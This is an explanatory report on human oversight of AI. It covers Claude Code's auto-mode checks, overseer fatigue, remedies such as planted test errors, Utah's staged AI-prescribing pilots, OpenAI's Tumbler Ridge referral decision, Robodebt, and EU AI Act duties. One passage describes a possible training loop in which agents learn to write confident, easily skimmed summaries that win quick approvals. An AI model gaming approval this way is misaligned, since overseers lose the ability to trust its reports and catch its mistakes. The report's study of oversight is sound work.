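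Several people still have some control. Anthropic's engineers wrote the fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block. A company's administrators can add rules or turn auto mode off. The user can interrupt, and goes back to approving actions if the check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. The user then resembles Bainbridge's plant operator, who has little to do for a long period and then takes over when something has gone wrong.

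Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its earlier post said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The advice is sensible, but it requires users to realise beforehand that a task is high-stakes, whereas the old prompts at least stopped them before the agent acted.

### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

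Mitchell and colleagues argue that boredom with prompts is only part of the problem, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, saying that as the agent does more of the work, its users find it harder to understand what they are approving.

The evidence for a lasting decline is limited. The paper cites developers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether someone becomes worse at catching an agent's mistakes over several months. The tester study measures detection, but only within a session, and people may recover after a night's sleep. The colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skills, and they concerned doctors who used AI as an aid. Relying on AI plausibly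 weakens some skills, but nobody has shown that overseeing it does additional damage.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in how companies train agents. A tired overseer tends to approve quickly, especially when the agent writes a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, it will reward such summaries. These make careful review harder, which leads to more quick approvals. This could happen without any designer intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show it happening in a deployed product.

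Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan that is already running. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Claude Code's users did adapt, but many did so by turning off its requests for approval.

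Reading an explanation takes attention, which overseers are running out of. Software also can't stop an employer from rewarding speed. Others still expect better explanations and more detailed logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are software features.

Oversight might become unnecessary if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. The paper argues that nobody has built such systems, and that companies can't do so by training on human preferences if the humans approve things they haven't read. This is a good reason not to treat approvals as proof that a system is safe, but it doesn't rule out training methods that depend less on approvals.

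The paper says less about replacing human approval with an automated check. It supports automated checks for properties that require no judgement, and suggests that "guardian agents" could watch for signs that an overseer is struggling. Auto mode goes beyond those automated checks because it has to judge what the user meant to allow.

### Six remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support overseers, some for developers of AI agents and some for organisations that use them. They recommend combining several. Most of their evidence comes from earlier research on other kinds of automation.

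**Deciding first** means that overseers record their own view, such as a radiologist's diagnosis, before they see the AI's. This also gives auditors something to examine. Deciding first did not help the physicians who judged heart sounds, and there is some evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It also doesn't suit agents very well, because a programmer can't predict the forty commands an agent will use to fix a bug. She could instead specify which folders and accounts the agent may use, and have the software block access to any others.

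In **batch review**, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes. People can judge related changes more easily together than one command at a time, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that they engage more with a whole task. But the review comes after the agent has acted, so it suits only changes that someone can undo. A long list of changes can also be tedious to read, and developers sometimes assume that code is correct because it passed its automated tests.

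**Gating consequential actions** means that the agent stops before a serious step and asks for explicit verification, perhaps with several options to choose from. This saves people's attention for decisions that need it, but the software must recognise which steps are serious. The testers' poor results early in a session also suggest that even a rare prompt can fail if people don't understand it. A good gate might ask whether "clean up old branches" was supposed to include the copies on a shared server, which the user can answer without being an expert in commands.

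**Planted test errors** are known mistakes that an organisation inserts to measure how many the overseer catches. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Anthropic's tester study used the same idea and revealed a failure that the approval rate alone could not have shown. Planted errors might also improve detection, since people in Wolfe's experiment missed far fewer tools when tools were common.

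A small number of planted errors is weak evidence of one person's skill, though. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of mistakes has about a one in six chance of catching at least eight out of ten planted errors, and would then look much better than they are. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the test without doing the job better. They suggest treating a missed error as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training.

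**Rotation** means that people alternate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The paper cites a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people monitored an automated system that sometimes failed. They detected more failures after doing its job by hand for ten minutes. Rotation costs money because the organisation loses some of the speed it bought the AI for. A freelance programmer has nobody to swap with, but she could still do some of her work without AI.

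**Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary.** The person who approves an output should not gain from its approval. This follows from Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers need fitting intentions, and it would rule out paying claims reviewers for speed. Mitchell and colleagues don't cite an experiment that measures the effect of this separation. But an independent reviewer may know less about the work. With a personal AI agent, the user who wants the task finished is normally also the only person available to check it.

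Planted errors, rotation and separate reviewers have an important advantage over prompts because they don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. But an employer or someone else has to organise them, so people who use an agent at home rely almost entirely on what its designers have built in.

### A graded scheme in Utah

Designers and regulators can also reduce oversight in stages, as a product proves reliable. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses from eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and the pilot excludes children and pregnant patients.

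Two accounts explain the stages, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026):

| Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, with two physicians for each | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, after the app has sent it |
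| All later patients | A sample of at least 10 percent | Monthly |

Physicians can prevent a mistake only in the first stage. In the second they can correct it within about a week, and in the third they mostly look for patterns. According to Holland & Knight, the app advances after its hundredth patient only if its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95 percent of the time and it never misses a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not get the drug.

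These conditions are strict, but a hundred patients are too few to prove much. If ten of them had a hard stop and the app caught all ten, it might still miss up to about a quarter of such cases in the long run. Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. That should reduce the uncertainty if the test cases resembled Utah's patients.

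Agreement is also a flawed measure, because physicians who approve everything without looking will agree with the app 100 percent of the time and make it appear ready for less oversight. Careless review could therefore let the company reduce oversight sooner. Utah could guard against this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, or by including a few patients whom the app should have refused.

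In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a more cautious schedule, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, after the state's medical licensing board complained about a lack of clinical oversight, the Utah Department of Commerce said in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal. State of Utah slides reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is more informative than a fixed 95 percent target because doctors often disagree about treatment, but it has the same weakness if the clinicians saw the AI's answer first.

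Nolla's pilot has other safeguards. A physician from outside the company, chosen by the licensing board, oversees the reviews. Patients can message a doctor at any time. The company must report harmful events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy audits companies while their agreements are active.

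These safeguards matter most in the final stage. Suppose the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten went to patients who should not have received them. A random 10 percent sample would contain one of the ten on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using the creams. Nolla is also exploring birth control, where a monthly sample would be a much poorer safeguard because some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots.

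## Who else can step in once a product is in use?

A physician who finds a bad prescription in Nolla's monthly sample can contact the patient but can't repair the app that wrote it. Only the company can do that, and the state of Utah helps decide whether the pilot continues. Most AI products have people besides the person at the screen who can step in, including managers at the deployer, engineers at the provider and government regulators. They could prevent far more harm than any single reviewer, but they often don't know about the harm or have reasons not to act.

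### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and give an example of each:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with performance over many cases, to prevent future harm. A system designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model.
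- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer uses reports from patients to demand that the model be retrained.

One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist might override the brain-bleed detector on one scan and also report a recurring mistake that she can't fix herself.

A hospital needs more than the first layer because each radiologist sees so few of the software's misses that they probably wouldn't notice if it got worse. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists and 40 patients with brain bleeds a month, and the software starts to miss 10 percent of bleeds instead of 5 percent. The hospital's misses rise from two a month to four. The average radiologist goes from seeing one every five months to one every two and a half, which hardly anyone would notice. If the same thing happens at 100 such hospitals, misses rise from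 200 a month to 400, and a provider that kept count would notice within a week or two.

But the provider can count the misses only if radiologists report them, because the software has no record of a bleed it failed to find. The provider's total can also hide a local problem. If the software gets worse at just one of the 100 hospitals, perhaps because of a new scanner, the total rises only from 200 to 202. That hospital's own safety officer is more likely to notice.

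Extra layers of oversight can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each assume the other was dealing with a problem.

### Who sees the harm, and who can stop it?

The table compares the people who might step in. The entries describe typical cases, and the speeds are rough.

| Who | What they see | What they can change | How fast | What they gain or lose by acting |
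|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline overseer | One case in detail | That case | Seconds to hours | Protects one person, but falls behind on other work and may annoy a manager |
| Deployer's management | Local totals, audits and complaints | Staffing and local rules; can stop using the product | Days to months | Avoids harm and lawsuits, but loses the savings it bought the product for |
| Provider | Patterns across all users; single cases only if someone flags them | The product itself, for everyone; can withdraw it | Hours for a setting, months for a new model | Protects its reputation, but may lose sales and has to admit a fault |
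| Regulator | What companies disclose, plus complaints and incident reports | Can demand changes, and in some cases impose fines or a ban | Usually months or years | Protects the public, but risks a court fight or blame for blocking a useful product |
| Affected person | Their own circumstances and the result, though perhaps not that AI was involved | Very little; can complain, appeal or sue | Weeks to years | May get the decision reversed, but pays in time, money and stress |

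The provider can change the product for everyone but rarely sees what happened to one person. Someone affected by a decision may know at once that it rests on a false assumption, but can usually only complain.

OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT is an example of what a provider sees. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company also reported that fewer than 2 percent of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test with more than a dozen accounts. It found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a conversation turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense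 Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Whoever is right, parents can't learn from an average across all teenagers whether they will receive an alert.

Regulators can demand information that nobody else can get, but they are slow. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts began investigating ChatGPT in 2023 and published their findings in 2026. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reported that OpenAI had trained early models on personal information without valid consent. By then the company had retired those models, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The investigation still led OpenAI to agree to filter names and phone numbers out of its training data and to tell users more clearly that it may review their chats.

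### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI had seen this individual case, so a lack of information can't fully explain why nobody told the police.

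In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. The company closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police.

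Survivors and victims' families describe the decision differently in their lawsuits. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part.

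No court has ruled on these allegations, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported much the same about the reviewers, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Employees thought Van Rootselaar's descriptions of gun violence, written over several days, might signal real violence. They wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Some of the people who had read the conversations therefore probably recognised the danger but lacked the authority to report it.

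It is still unclear who made the final decision. OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. His testimony fits Kwon's account but doesn't identify anyone.

Banning Van Rootselaar's account did not stop her from opening a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect her.

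In a November court filing, OpenAI pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school, and that her use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This makes it less likely that anyone could have predicted this particular attack, but the reviewers only had to decide whether the police should find out more about her, which OpenAI could not do itself.

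People outside the company had great difficulty finding out what had happened. At a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack, OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the account (The Canadian Press, *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It may not yet have connected the account to the attack, and it asked for contact details for the RCMP the following day. The province sued in September, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the logs with only narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*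 gave the unsealing date as 8 December, almost ten months after the attack.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI had started to revise its rules on police referrals before the attack and went further afterwards. O'Leary wrote that the company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers them to police, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

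The minister, Evan Solomon, then asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The request was sensible, since a threshold that was wrong for one user was probably wrong for others.

By autumn OpenAI was referring many more people to law enforcement. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests a rough figure of about 15 to 30 a year before the attack. Even if the old figure was 30, OpenAI now refers people more than 25 times as often, though part of the increase may come from growth in users. The total doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or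 how many dangerous users the company still missed. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

It also announced that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers, even if they show no violent intent, and will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. Only a provider can step in on this scale, since no reviewer could intervene in every such conversation.

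### Should companies report more users to the police?

Reporting more users to the police can also harm people. According to *Mint*'s summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to settle the criteria for referrals, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted to report far more of them, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company has noted that police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family. In one case, a teenager in Texas role-played a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't prove the decision was right, because he may still have been dangerous.

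ChatGPT has so many users that false alarms are hard to avoid. If a chatbot had 100 million users and ten were planning an attack, a review process that caught nine of them and wrongly reported only one harmless user in 100,000 would still report about 1,000 harmless people to the police, more than 100 for every attacker it caught. These figures are invented, but any search for something so rare has the same problem. Lowering the threshold for reporting catches more attackers but also reports more innocent people. Experts could improve this trade-off if they are better at telling the two apart.

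In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against legally requiring companies to report more to the police. He warns that if the standard for reporting is too low, police could investigate people for what they wrote in private. He also sees no obvious reason why such a rule would stop at chatbots, since technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. He would require companies to publish their referral standards and annual totals, and have the government help set uniform standards if the existing ones are too strict.

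His proposal would have let outsiders criticise OpenAI's threshold before February 2026. But a company can follow a bad process faithfully, and outsiders couldn't tell from annual totals whether it had ignored its investigators. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are the people who make money from them. An independent body that could inspect a sample of the cases a company decided not to report would meet Marple's objection. It would also meet part of Geist's, since it wouldn't require sending more names to the police. It would have to read private conversations, though, so it would need strict confidentiality rules.

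### Robodebt

In Tumbler Ridge, one company controlled both the product and the information about a single user. Thousands of people could see the errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the government kept it going for years. Robodebt matched two sets of records and did simple arithmetic, without machine learning, but it is one of the best-documented failures of oversight in an automated system.

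Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for the year. The system divided this total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, and could calculate that she owed money.

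Officials used to look into mismatches themselves, for example by asking an employer for payslips. The new scheme left recipients to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The first letters did not include a phone number for the compliance team. With most of the human work gone, cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. Once the letters went out, recipients complained that their debts were wrong, and some frontline staff told their managers the same. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish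 decisions at that level, so other recipients could not find out about his ruling.

Ministers and senior officials had the power to stop the scheme, which the commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But they had defended it in public, and it was expected to save more than a billion Australian dollars. The government stopped using averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. A judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

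Restoring review by an official would have helped, as human reviewers did in Michigan's unemployment agency, but only if the official could reject the averaging rule. A reviewer who only checked that the system had divided by 26 correctly would have approved almost every unlawful debt.

### Oversight as a relationship between people

The Robodebt staff and recipients knew what was wrong, but nobody with power listened to them. Banks (2026) offers a way to think about this kind of failure in *Humans-around-the-loop*, arguing that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on one person's relationship with a machine. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that professionals in fields such as radiology, policing and law develop their expertise through dealings with others. Banks reasons that people must develop the ability to oversee an AI in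 the same way, and that a company therefore can't guarantee it by training each overseer separately.

Banks discusses how the professionals who use an AI relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken the relationships among professionals. A radiologist who sees a high-confidence score may not ask a colleague, and both then miss a chance to learn. Chatbots may also make people less willing to hear criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this.

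Professionals who have good relations with developers can help improve the product by collecting and correcting data, monitoring models with engineers, and explaining what matters in their work. For example, hospitals and providers could have radiologists and engineers review missed bleeds together every month, which would also give the provider the case-level information it usually lacks.

Banks argues from sociology and does not test whether better relationships lead to fewer errors. Close relationships could also do harm, for instance if a hospital's safety officer became reluctant to embarrass a friendly vendor. And people can talk constantly without anything changing. OpenAI's investigators discussed Van Rootselaar's account with colleagues but, according to most reports, lost the argument.

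### The power to suspend a product

FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion article about US federal agencies, argues that having a reviewer present matters less than deciding, before the agency starts using a product, who has the power to suspend it, require further review and accept responsibility when things go wrong.

At Robodebt's peak, an official who carefully checked 50 debts a day would have got through 250 a week, or about 1 percent of the cases. Someone with the power to suspend the scheme could have stopped all of them in a day.

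But ministers had that power throughout, and OpenAI's leaders could have called the police. Authority did little good when the people who held it had other reasons not to use it. The power to suspend a product would be safer with someone who hears about individual cases and wouldn't lose money or be embarrassed by suspending it. The clinical lead in Gaube and colleagues' hospital comes close to this. She works with the radiologists who see the errors, and can suspend the detector for just the types of scan where it has gone wrong.

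How readily someone should pause a product depends on how much harm the pause would do. A welfare agency can stop collecting debts for a month while it investigates, because people who really owe money will still owe it afterwards. A hospital that switches off its brain-bleed detector may leave an urgent scan waiting in the queue, so a few complaints from radiologists would justify an audit but not yet a complete shutdown.

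## What does the law demand before any harm occurs?

Most hospitals decide for themselves whether a clinical lead may suspend a brain-bleed detector. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make much of this kind of oversight a legal duty. Companies will have to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use those systems will have to appoint suitable overseers. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Europeans depend mainly on an older data protection law, which restricts important decisions made without human involvement. The UK, California and Colorado have rules with a similar aim.

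### Which products count as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that is covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I to the Act, such as a medical device, and that needs an independent assessment before sale. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists those uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and border control. The brain-bleed detector would normally fall under Annex I and a CV-screening tool under Annex III.

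The provider first assesses whether its own system is high-risk, under the supervision of regulators. This creates a temptation to understate the risk, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit. Under this non-binding draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such a use.

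Involving a person doesn't exempt a provider from the rules either. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), under the draft, human involvement can count only as evidence that the system has a minor role, such as preparing files for someone else to assess. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* gives employers the same warning and notes that the hiring category includes CV filtering and candidate evaluation.

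### What the provider must design

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A company whose product shows loan officers only a score, such as 37 out of 100, could therefore break the law even if all the banks that buy it employ excellent loan officers.

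Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is supposed to be a last line of defence, so a provider can't sell an inaccurate product and rely on its users to catch the errors.

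Article 14(3) requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build a measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out. In a guide to the article, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood. The software proposes the wrong dose, and no doctor checks it. The provider might build in a maximum dose or instruct clinics to have a doctor approve any large change. The guide's rule of thumb is that the less control a person can have over a system, the stricter the other checks on it need to be.

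Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and deal with them
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

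These abilities cover two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight well. Being able to override and stop a system gives overseers causal power, and understanding the system and its output gives them epistemic access. The abilities contribute much less to self-control, because people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. The trained physicians in Pakistan, for example, still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. None of the abilities concerns fitting intentions, so a claims reviewer who earns a bonus for speed could have all five and still lack such intentions.

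Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one false match in a hundred would get past both. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because both are looking at the same two similar faces.

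The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government may have good reasons for an exemption, for example when a border post has only one officer on duty at night. But in these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What the deployer must do

Even with a well-designed product, an overseer needs an employer who lets them use it properly. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers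 that use an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must inform those people.

Article 26 also turns the power to suspend a product into a duty. A deployer must stop using a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, and must inform both the regulator and the provider or distributor. The Australian officials who kept Robodebt going could have broken a rule like this for years. However, the Act might not have covered Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, because its definition of AI excludes much ordinary software.

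The deployer can monitor a system properly only if the provider explains what to look for. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain, including the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

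When someone suffers serious harm, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the regulator. The provider must also report to the regulator, normally within 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental-rights law, so illegal discrimination by a hiring tool can count. Under draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

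Many deployers may not expect this much work. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps them prepare calls "That is the vendor's job" a common misconception.

### A hiring tool and its two owners

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and by default hides every applicant who scores below 50. In testing, the company noticed that the tool underrates people with foreign qualifications. A parcel company uses the tool to fill 60 jobs from 3,000 applicants, and it hides 1,800 of the applicants.

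| | Software company (provider) | Parcel company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests the tool, designs it so that recruiters can question and override scores, and warns about foreign qualifications in the instructions | Chooses recruiters with competence, training and authority, and gives them support |
| During use | Collects and analyses data on how well the tool performs | Follows the instructions, monitors the tool, keeps logs and informs applicants |
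| When something goes wrong | Investigates, corrects the fault and reports serious incidents | Informs the provider and the regulator, and suspends the tool if it presents a risk |

Some failures are clearly one company's responsibility. If the software company leaves the warning about foreign qualifications out of the instructions, it has broken Article 13, and an engineer who knows this may be able to report it under EU whistleblower law. If the parcel company forbids its recruiters to invite anyone with a low score, it denies them the authority that Article 26 requires.

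Fault is harder to assign if the recruiters don't have enough time. A recruiter with two working days to review the 1,200 visible applicants has 48 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on each would take a week, and reading all 3,000 CVs at that pace would take two and a half weeks. The Act sets no minimum time. The parcel company must provide "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources. The software company must specify oversight measures, but it doesn't control the recruiters' working hours. A regulator could decide that 48 seconds is too little support, though the parcel company would probably reply that the instructions never gave a figure.

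The hidden applicants raise a similar problem. The software company can point out that anyone can switch the filter off, and the parcel company can answer that it used the product with its default settings. Designers know that most people keep default settings, so a regulator could reasonably blame the software company, although Article 14 doesn't mention defaults.

Both companies may also miss a pattern of discrimination. No recruiter would see it in one CV, and the provider doesn't automatically know who got the job. The provider must check its data for bias before selling the tool. Under the 2026 amendments, deployers of high-risk systems may also use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes clear that this doesn't oblige them to look.

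The largest gap could open if the parcel company uses an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying a specialised tool. A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider. The parcel company would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for a product it did not design. The chatbot's maker must normally help by sharing documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. That exemption is fair to a company that actually discourages such uses, but it leaves the applicants relying on an overseer who can't change the product and has no right to the designer's help.

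In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise how the Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. They argue that human oversight is meant to reduce bias, make someone answerable and bring empathy to decisions, but that the Act only partly provides the means. For example, it has no provisions on oversight across a whole organisation or on how long oversight should last. Their criticism predates the 2026 amendments, which direct the Commission to write guidelines on deployers' duties as well as providers'. Good guidelines could settle how much time counts as support and who answers for a default.

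### When the rules start

The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If the hiring tool had been on sale since October 2027 with the same design, the parcel company could buy it in 2029 and neither company would have these oversight duties. Many products will lose the exemption because AI companies update them often, but providers now have a reason to avoid redesigns that would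 make their products easier to oversee. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Several other parts of the Act apply earlier:

- Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer can't have software score how enthusiastic its staff look on video.
- Since 2 August 2026 companies have had transparency duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* explain. For example, people must normally be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot.
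- A ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator.

A general duty to train staff also applies, but the EU weakened it in July. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter duty to give overseers competence and training is in Article 26, which does not yet apply.

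### When a score is already the decision

A rejected applicant can already rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

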